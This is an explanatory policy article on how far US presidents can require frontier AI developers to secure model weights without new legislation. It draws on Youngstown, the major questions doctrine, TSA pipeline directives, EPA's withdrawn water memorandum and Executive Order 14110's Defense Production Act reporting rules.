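# What US Presidents Can and Cannot Make AI Companies Do About Security Without a New Law

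## Where a president's power over private companies comes from

Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. Companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability are called frontier AI developers. The federal government buys from some of them and tests some of their models, but it does not own the models, and Congress has passed no general law requiring the companies to protect them from theft. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump instead relied on orders, memoranda and federal agencies. How much a president can do this way depends on law about presidential power that is much older than AI, and on what there is to protect.

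### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by running enormous amounts of data through the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, explains that the weights are a thief's most attractive target because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training takes computing power, data and know-how, and RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time.

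A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do either with a stolen copy on a server in another country. A foreign government that obtains stolen weights gets the results of a rival's research at almost no cost, including whatever military or hacking value the model has, with none of the developer's restrictions. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

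Besides model weights, an AI company's secrets include the techniques and design know-how behind its models, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). This knowledge is spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they fill terabytes for a frontier model, they are stored in places the company can list, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file. It therefore makes sense for a legal duty to cover weights, though a company could comply fully and still lose the ideas that would help a competitor train its own model.

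A weight-security duty is a binding obligation on a developer to protect its weights from theft or tampering. The developer would have to store the weights in isolation, limit who has access, vet those people, let outsiders test its security, and promptly report any theft. RAND sorted such measures into five cumulative security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
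|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, incident reporting |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat program, software interfaces that resist copying, expert teams hired to attack the system |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for staff |
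| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected storage network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from May 2026, proposes requirements for that level. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some insisted that a developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offered the levels as guidance, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." An official who makes them mandatory has to settle those disagreements and defend the decision if a company sues.

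### Orders, memoranda and rules

An executive order is a published presidential instruction to federal agencies. A presidential memorandum has the same legal basis. Presidents often use memoranda for national security matters and sometimes classify them. The label matters little in court. Both instruct executive branch officials, not company employees.

A president's instruction can bind a company only if Congress has already passed a statute that gives the president or an agency some power over private parties. The president tells the agency to use that power, and the agency writes a rule, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. In some cases, it instead sends a demand or a letter to a single company. A company that disobeys the rule violates the statute, which sets the penalties.

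Presidents sometimes give orders to private parties directly instead of acting through an agency. For example, sanctions orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign transactions during declared emergencies, can forbid Americans to deal with named persons. Those orders are also binding because Congress authorized them. A presidential command to a private company has essentially no legal force unless a statute or the Constitution itself authorizes it.

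An order is also easy to undo. The next president can revoke it with a signature, whereas an agency normally has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw a final rule.

### The steel seizure

The leading case on what a president may do without a statute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, after months of failed contract talks with the steel companies, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer then issued orders calling on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days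 later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure, they won by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers did not claim that a statute authorized the order. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the lawyers admitted that Truman had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose procedure the lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants hit by strikes. On the Constitution, Black held that a president's command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to keep production going, and that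 a president's duty to execute the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker."

Lawyers today rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done. Jackson sorted the possibilities into three:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is at its maximum, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
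- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. This is Jackson's "zone of twilight," where the result is likely to turn on events more than on legal theory.
- The act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb," and survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had already addressed such situations with three statutory policies and Truman had used none of them. One let the government seize a plant that failed to fill obligatory orders, and another let it condemn property it needed. The third, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, provided for mediation and cooling-off periods, but not seizure, in strikes that threatened the wider economy.

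A president who ordered AI companies to guard their model weights, citing no statute, would argue that the order falls in the twilight zone because Congress has neither imposed nor forbidden such a duty. The companies would answer, as Jackson did, that Congress has already legislated in this area. It has set procedures for how a president may direct industrial production, control exports and respond to foreign emergencies, and the order would ignore them. In ordinary times the companies have the stronger argument. But Justice Harold Burton, who also voted against Truman, left open the case of "an imminent invasion or threatened attack," and a president who learned that a theft was in progress would cite him.

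Jackson's and Black's opinions weaken two other replies. The first is that the weights are vital to national defense. Steel was too, and Jackson wrote that a commander in chief may not, without support of law, seize property merely because the military needs it. The second is that a security order takes nothing, since the company keeps its servers and profits. But Black also objected that Truman had acted as a legislature does, by announcing a policy, setting rules of conduct to carry it out and authorizing an official to write more of them. An order on how a company must store its weights has the same form.

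### Reading an old statute to cover AI

So the president needs a statute, and most of the statutes that might apply predate frontier AI. Judges decide whether those statutes cover what the president wants AI companies to do, and they have become less willing to defer to the government's interpretation.

For forty years, courts followed the *Chevron* decision of 1984 and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the best reading is, so the exact verbs in an old statute matter a great deal. They may still give weight to an interpretation an agency adopted early and has held ever since, but this does little for a department that first decides in the 2020s that a 1950 law covers server rooms. Congress can also give an agency discretion in plain words,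 and a court will then mostly check that the agency stays within the limits Congress set.

The major questions doctrine makes the government's task harder still, because it requires judges to find clear authorization from Congress before accepting that the executive branch has a power of vast economic and political significance. The law firm Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* traces the idea through earlier opinions, including Justice Antonin Scalia's 2014 statement, "We expect Congress to speak clearly." The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Earlier that year, it had refused to read a workplace law's phrase "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans. In 2023, it refused to read "waive or modify" as permission to cancel $430 billion of student debt. The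 wording of the law could have supported the government's reading in each case.

The most recent large test involved IEEPA, which lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the importation of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on the power to "regulate" imports to put tariffs on goods from all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to Washington University law professor Ronald Levin in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

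All six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA, read in its ordinary sense, does not authorize tariffs. The statute lists the president's powers in nine verbs and does not mention duties or taxes. When Congress delegates its tariff power, it does so explicitly and with limits, and no earlier president had found that power in IEEPA. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that section. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, would not have applied it to a foreign affairs statute such as IEEPA.

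Levin concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to, partly because Barrett now describes her version of it as ordinary interpretation. An AI company may not notice much difference. With or without the doctrine, the justices asked what the words covered, how Congress usually grants such a power and what earlier presidents had done. On a weight-security duty each of those questions gives the government some trouble:

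- Congress wrote the DPA in 1950 and IEEPA in 1977, with nothing like model weights in view.
- When Congress has wanted security rules at private sites it has known how to say so, as it did for nuclear plants and, until the program lapsed in 2023, for high-risk chemical facilities.
- Before 2023, practice under the older statutes ran to production orders, industry surveys and sanctions. It did not extend to how a software company guards its own product.

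The government has three counterarguments. First, the majority relied heavily on the difference between taxing and regulating, and a tariff is a tax, while ordering a company to isolate its servers is plainly regulation. Second, *Learning Resources* left open how far the power to "regulate" imports goes, and it distinguished IEEPA from a 1962 trade law that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. A statute with language like that gives a president more discretion. Third, a requirement imposed on a handful of AI developers is far smaller in scale than a tariff on world trade, although Roberts's list of earlier major questions cases included one involving "billions of dollars in compliance costs," and rebuilding several companies' data centers could plausibly cost that much.

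The justices might also vote differently than they did over tariffs. Kagan has read broad health and safety statutes generously in past dissents, and the three justices who sided with Trump wanted to give presidents more latitude in foreign affairs. A domestic security rule aimed at foreign spies could appeal to both Kagan and those three, or to none of them.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes more definitely that an agency will need new legislation before it can run an approval system for AI, because of the major questions doctrine and other principles of administrative law. The system it considers would let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model. A company under a security duty could still train and sell any model it likes, but at a higher cost, so the conclusion applies only partly to security duties.

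### The lines at the bottom of every order

Most modern executive orders end with nearly the same boilerplate, in which the president concedes most of the limits described above.

Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law." The president thereby gives up any claim that the order itself creates new power. An official told to secure AI laboratories on those terms must first find a law that authorizes action. If there is none, the official can comply by doing nothing. The phrase can help a modest order survive in court, but it does little for an ambitious one. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on similar wording when it upheld an order on construction contracts, because an agency whose statute forbade the instruction would follow the statute. In 2018 the appeals court in San Francisco held that such a phrase could not save an order on grants to cities,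 because the order's plain command was unlawful.

The order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations." Only Congress can appropriate money, so the order doesn't promise any funding. If an order calls for government inspectors, background investigations or grants for hardened data centers, agencies can pay for them only with funds Congress has already made available for such purposes. The clause doesn't change who pays the company's own costs, which is normally the company.

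Under the last standard clause, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If the Commerce Department ignores an instruction to protect model weights, a rival company or a worried citizen cannot use the order to make it act. Companies subject to the order keep any rights they have to sue under statutes and the Constitution, as the steel companies did. Lawsuits over an order therefore tend to challenge the government for doing too much, since hardly anyone can sue it for doing too little.

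### A developer with no federal contract

An example shows where each of these limits applies. Suppose a frontier AI developer sells nothing to the federal government, and the president orders it to keep its model weights on isolated systems and vet everyone with access to them. On RAND's scale, the isolation alone belongs to SL4, the level meant to keep out most state hackers.

The government can add security requirements to its contracts, but a company without a government contract is a hard case because it has agreed to no terms. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security, noted that purchasing conditions reach only developers who choose to do business with the government. The study's one model that covers every high-risk developer assumes that Congress passes new legislation.

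If the president cites no statute, the order very probably fails under *Youngstown*. If the president does cite one, the question becomes which. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written around 2024, ranks the possibilities from most to least promising:

1. the Defense Production Act
2. export controls, which the Commerce Department runs under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018
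3. emergency powers, chiefly IEEPA, with section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 a long way behind
4. conditions on federal contracts and grants
5. the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive business practices
6. government review of foreign investment
7. the Atomic Energy Act
8. copyright law
9. antitrust law
10. the statutes against biological and chemical weapons
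11. the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs dangerous pathogens and toxins

The ranking predates the tariff ruling and addresses a broader question than theft, namely whether the government could track and license advanced models and the hardware that runs them. The Institute deliberately considered a wide range of authorities, including some that it expected to face serious legal challenges. Its short answer on whether existing law could support a complete oversight regime was "no." Requiring companies to isolate servers and vet staff would demand much less of them, and presidents have already tried the first four authorities in the ranking on AI in some form.

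## Cybersecurity orders for pipelines and water utilities

Between 2012 and 2023, presidents and federal agencies tried to make the operators of pipelines, water systems and other essential services protect their computers from hackers, mostly without new legislation. They managed to impose binding duties on pipeline companies but not on water utilities, mainly because the agency responsible for water utilities had a weaker statute.

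### A failed bill and a voluntary framework

In 2012, President Barack Obama supported the Cybersecurity Act, a Senate bill to protect the networks behind critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, water and banking whose failure would harm the whole country. The bill needed 60 votes to end debate. It got 52 in August, according to Rosenzweig, a homeland security consultant, and 51 in November, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, had fought the bill, The Washington Times (2012) reported.

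The White House was by then considering an executive order. A spokeswoman conceded in SecurityWeek's *White House Mulls Move* that an order would give the government no new powers and could not replace a law. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who sponsored the bill, said in The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time* that an order could not, for example, protect companies from lawsuits after a cyberattack.

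Obama signed Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write a cybersecurity framework with industry, and NIST published the first version a year later. The framework lists results a company should aim for, such as knowing which devices it owns and detecting intruders, and leaves the methods to the company. It was voluntary, like Trump's 2026 framework for frontier AI.

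The order did not make companies disclose whether they used the framework, so uptake is hard to measure. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also did not track who adopted its voluntary guidelines for pipelines and railroads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), and critics complained that the guidelines were unenforceable and that companies applied them unevenly. Later attempts at regulation did use the NIST framework. For example, a rule that TSA proposed in 2024 would require pipeline operators to compare their security each year with a target based on it.

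### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

On May 8, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted operations because of ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The shutdown lasted about a week and, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2021), disrupted fuel supplies throughout the East Coast. Before the end of May, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a binding security directive to the owners of critical pipelines.

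The law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) after the September 11, 2001 attacks made it responsible for security in every mode of transportation, including pipelines. Under section 114(l) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, TSA can issue a directive immediately, without publishing a draft or taking comments, if it decides that this is necessary to protect transportation security. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. TSA therefore did not need a new law or an executive order to issue cybersecurity directives for pipelines.

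TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements* (2021) lists what the first directive required of operators:

- report confirmed and potential cybersecurity incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's main civilian cyberdefense agency
- name a cybersecurity coordinator who is available at all hours
- review current practices
- identify gaps and fixes, and report the results to TSA and CISA within 30 days

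A second directive, in July 2021, required operators to put specific defensive measures in place. The railroads, which were about to get similar directives, called them unnecessary. Their association's cybersecurity expert, Thomas Farmer, told a House committee that TSA had never answered the industry's own proposal, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA's new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR's Farmer tells Congress*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that two members of the federal commission that regulates interstate energy had called for mandatory pipeline rules like those for the electric grid, and that some lawmakers doubted TSA was the right regulator.

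In July 2022, TSA reissued the second directive after what TSA (2022) called "extensive input from industry stakeholders." The new version set the security results operators had to achieve but let them choose how to achieve them. Operators still had to divide up their networks, restrict access and monitor for intruders. These measures remain in the 2025 version, according to the security company Dragos' summary, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). Dividing networks and restricting access are close to what RAND recommends for model weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023) explains that a 2023 revision added more detailed requirements to test defenses and document the results.

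The directives expire, generally after a year, unless TSA renews them. TSA has kept renewing them, including in May 2025 under President Trump, and in January 2026 it still required critical pipeline companies to submit security plans for its approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026). So the duties survived a change of president and party, which many executive orders don't, but an administration could end them by letting the directives expire.

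A permanent rule would be harder to undo, but TSA has been slow to finish one. It asked for early comments in 2022 and published a proposal in November 2024. The proposal would cover 293 operators, 115 of them pipelines and the rest railroads, transit agencies and bus companies, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. As of June 2026, five years after the Colonial attack, the rule was not final and pipeline cybersecurity still depended on emergency directives. The Congressional Research Service thought Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the rule.

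### The water memorandum

The Safe Drinking Water Act leaves most enforcement to the states. State inspectors visit water systems about every three years for a "sanitary survey" of their equipment and operations. On March 3, 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the states a memorandum requiring them to evaluate cybersecurity during these visits or through another state program.

Inside Energy & Environment's *EPA Requires States to Address the Cybersecurity of Public Water Systems* (2023) quotes EPA's argument that existing regulations already required inspectors to check the equipment that produces and distributes safe water. Many utilities now run that equipment with operational technology, the computers that control pumps and valves, so EPA reasoned that an inspector could not judge whether the equipment was adequate without also judging whether its controls were secure.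 The argument has some basis, since a hacker who controls the chemical dosing can make the water unsafe. EPA also said, in effect, that it could skip the usual draft and public comments because it was only interpreting a rule already in force.

On April 17, the attorneys general of Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two national associations of water utilities joined the challenge. The challengers argued that EPA had imposed a new requirement without following the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act requires, and that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not allow it to expand the surveys this way.

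Their best evidence was a 2018 law that requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including the security of their computers, and to certify to EPA every five years that they have done so. They argued that Congress had chosen a method for water cybersecurity and EPA was substituting another. The steel companies had made much the same complaint about Truman in *Youngstown*.

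Industrial Cyber's *EPA withdraws controversial cybersecurity memorandum amid legal battle with states, water associations* reported that the utilities also had practical objections. They argued that many state agencies lacked the expertise to review cybersecurity, and that because the surveys had public notification requirements, attackers might learn from an inspection where a utility was weak. A government that inspected AI laboratories would also have to keep attackers from learning about weaknesses this way.

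On July 12, 2023, when the memorandum had been in force for little more than four months, the court granted a stay that paused it while the case went on. The associations had requested the stay, according to the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies (AMWA). EPA withdrew the memorandum in October. Radhika Fox, who headed EPA's water office, cited the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (2023). The court never decided whether EPA had read the law correctly.

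### What water utilities have to do now

EPA now "encourages all states to voluntarily review" water systems' cybersecurity, and offers assessments, advice and training. A 2018 law still requires larger systems to assess their risks, but many neglect this duty. In 2024 EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). EPA's inspector general also examined 1,062 large systems and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which serve about 26.6 million people. A statute therefore doesn't guarantee security either, particularly if it lets companies certify themselves, and a law on securing AI model weights could also fail if it relied on developers' own certificates.

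David Hinchman of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) that EPA has since reviewed its powers and found "significant limitations" in its authority to fill the gaps.

In July 2026 hackers attacked water systems in at least seven states. Minnesota alone reported an attack on more than 30 systems. *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*, by the consultancy AMPYX CYBER, says federal agencies described industrial controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, with passwords that an intruder could change. The inspections EPA had wanted could plausibly have caught some of these controllers, since a full three-year cycle would have passed by then, but only if the states had found people able to do the inspections.

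Two bills would supply the missing authority. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in August 2026 that would let EPA set standards, assess systems and order repairs. The other, H.R. 2594, would create an industry-led body to write the standards, subject to EPA's approval. The electric grid already has a similar arrangement. The American Water Works Association supports H.R. 2594, though it had asked the court to stop EPA's memorandum. Its members evidently object less to binding rules than to having EPA write them alone. Neither bill had advanced by late August 2026.

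### Which industry AI developers resemble

In practical terms, frontier AI developers are much more like pipeline operators than water utilities. They are few, large and private, and an attack on one could have national consequences. The Safe Drinking Water Act covers nearly 144,000 water systems, many of them tiny. An agency could send a security directive to every frontier developer in an afternoon, and most of them could afford to comply.

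Legally, though, the government is in a weaker position with AI developers than it was with water utilities. EPA had a statute about the safety of the product, a system of regular inspections and a list of regulated utilities. No agency has any of these for AI, let alone a statute like TSA's, which covers private operators, is expressly about security and allows immediate orders.

CISA's "binding operational directives" on cybersecurity apply only to federal civilian agencies, as AMPYX CYBER's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* points out. The Coast Guard does regulate private companies, but its cybersecurity rule for ships and ports, which took effect in 2025, applies only to operators that already needed security plans under a 2002 maritime law.

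The pipeline case still gives a president's lawyers some support. Congress passed the statute in 2001 with hijacked airplanes in mind, and TSA used it against ransomware twenty years later. An old law can cover a new threat if its subject is broad enough. That statute's subject was transportation security, which includes pipelines because they transport fuel. But to base a cybersecurity order on a statute about industrial production or exports, the government has to explain why guarding a server counts as producing or exporting something.

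The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 may come closest to covering AI developers. CISA's proposed rule under the act would require about 316,000 organizations, including information technology companies, to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. A large AI developer would probably count, and the theft of its weights could qualify as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The company would then have to report the theft, but the rule wouldn't require it to do anything beforehand to prevent it. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule was still pending in late September 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*.

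### Calling AI "critical infrastructure"

Presidents decide by memorandum which parts of the economy count as critical infrastructure. President Biden's 2024 memorandum lists 16 sectors, each with at least one federal agency in charge of coordinating its protection. AI is not one of the 16 sectors. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for an AI sector, with CISA in charge. The group's proposed sector covers model weights, data centers and chips (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

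A designation would mostly bring help. Companies could get threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an attack, often for free, and agencies would give them priority. This might be very useful to a developer facing foreign intelligence services. But the help depends on appropriations. According to Hinchman, the Department of Homeland Security's request for fiscal year 2027 was only about 58% of the previous year's funding for infrastructure assessments and related work.

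The designation would not by itself require developers to do anything. Water is already one of the 16 designated sectors, and EPA still could not keep its memorandum in force. Biden's memorandum directs agencies to set minimum security requirements, but they can impose those requirements on private companies only where a statute allows it. Trump ordered a review of Biden's memorandum in March 2025, which had led to no changes by May 2026.

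Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups had spent months lobbying for the designation, and that critics expected it to increase surveillance of people who oppose AI. These critics worry that companies and federal law enforcement would share more information about citizens. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models would eventually count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also expected agencies to fight over who would be in charge.

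### The developer with no federal contract

TSA issued security directives to pipeline operators, but it can't issue one to a frontier AI developer that sells nothing to the government, because the developer doesn't transport anything. CISA can't either, because the developer isn't a federal agency. The president could declare AI a critical infrastructure sector by signing an order. CISA might then offer to assess the developer's defenses, but the developer could decline.

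If an agency instead announced that an existing rule already covered the company's servers, the company could ask a court for a stay, as the water utilities did, and might well get one within months. Once the incident-reporting rule is final, the company would probably have to tell CISA if someone stole its weights. The president would need a different statute, such as the Defense Production Act, to make the company isolate its weights and vet its staff before any theft.

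## The 2023 order that made developers report on their security

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require companies building the most capable AI models to report information, including how they protected their model weights. The requirement applied whether or not a company had a federal contract. It did not require companies to improve poor protection, only to describe it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine.

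### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It also set a numerical test, which is easier to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. Until Commerce replaced this test, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

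Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, even if they trained no models themselves. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity.

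Cluster owners had to disclose the location and total computing power of each cluster. Developers had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and the physical and cyber measures that protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things, and what the company had done to make the model safer

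Section 4.2 required companies to disclose their security measures. It set no minimum standard of protection and gave Commerce no power to order improvements, so a company that kept its model weights on a poorly guarded server could have complied by reporting that it did.

Reporting may still have improved security a little. A company has to find every copy of its weights before it can tell the government who possesses them, and finding the copies is a sensible first step in protecting them. Executives who have to describe weak defenses to a federal agency may also decide to fix them first. But Commerce would end up with descriptions of every leading developer's defenses and the addresses of the largest data centers, which foreign intelligence services would very much want. The DPA requires officials to keep this information confidential, but that doesn't prevent hackers from stealing it.

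### What remains of the Defense Production Act

The DPA originally had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. One of the four was Title II, the power to requisition property, so a president can no longer use the Act to take a company's servers or weights. The other three titles survive:

- Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors and other companies produce ventilators.
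- Title III lets the president pay for production through purchases, subsidies and loans. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million of this money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).
- Title VII contains a mixture of other powers. The president can collect information from industry, and can approve agreements between competitors that might otherwise violate antitrust law.

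Presidents of both parties have stretched the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention."

Order 14110 cited the Act as a whole, but its wording matches section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The president can require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, premises and property, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

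Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, generally uses the power to survey one industry at a time. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America published an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to using 3D printing for defense. When the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the Act around 2024, the last such assessment of the AI industry was from 1994.

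### From a survey to a proposed rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. On September 11, it published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposing to make the survey a permanent system. Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned to do in the following six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them, which would take almost two years.

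Companies would also have to answer any follow-up questions from BIS, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that refused would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. BIS expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies," which would have paid for their own reports.

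The public had until October 11 to comment. BIS had still not issued a final rule when Trump took office 101 days later. A proposed rule isn't binding, so the quarterly reports never became mandatory. The January survey is the only mandatory data collection that the notice describes.

### Whether the Act reaches this far

The government made its legal case in the 2024 notice. The DPA defines "national defense" to include military production, homeland security and directly related activities. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI in their products, and BIS argued that the most capable models could improve those products further. BIS therefore wanted to know which companies could build such models and whether the models were reliable. It also wanted to know how well companies protected them, because the military can't depend on a model that an enemy might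 disable or manipulate.

This is a good argument for asking about tampering, but it is less convincing for theft. Someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the Pentagon can keep using it. Theft comes up only near the end of the notice, in a discussion of enemies who might use American models against the United States. The government could have put more emphasis on competitiveness. Under the Act, the competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense, and a rival with stolen weights would compete better.

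In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that the order exceeded the president's authority under the Act. Section 705 is broad, but the president can use it only to administer a statute whose purpose is to keep critical goods available for national defense. In Mehra's account, presidents had mostly used the Act for shortages and production problems, but AI was not in short supply, and Biden was worried about harms that might never happen or that had little to do with defense, such as discrimination and fraud. Mehra also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine because compliance could be expensive, but gave no figures.

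Some of these objections don't apply to Section 4.2, which mentions national defense and critical infrastructure but not discrimination or fraud. The cost argument also seems weak, since the few companies that had to report are very rich and can afford to file quarterly. Mehra accepts that a narrower order could be lawful, and thinks it reasonable to expect courts to defer if a president required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The president would have to name specific threats in the order and show how the reports served concrete defense needs. Biden's questions about model weights could probably have met those conditions if he had issued them separately.

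In May 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a different system, in which developers would give the government access to new models before release. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the DPA was an unlikely basis for making this mandatory. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that mainly help to administer the Act. Its information power, as more commonly understood, lets officials take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and property to find weak points in supply chains. Making a company hand over a model for vetting does not fit neatly into that power or any other in the Act.

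Their objection is strongest when the government wants the model itself. Asking who can log in to the servers that store the weights is much closer to an ordinary inspection of records. Biden's order fell between the two, because it demanded test results as well as facts about security but did not require companies to give the government their models.

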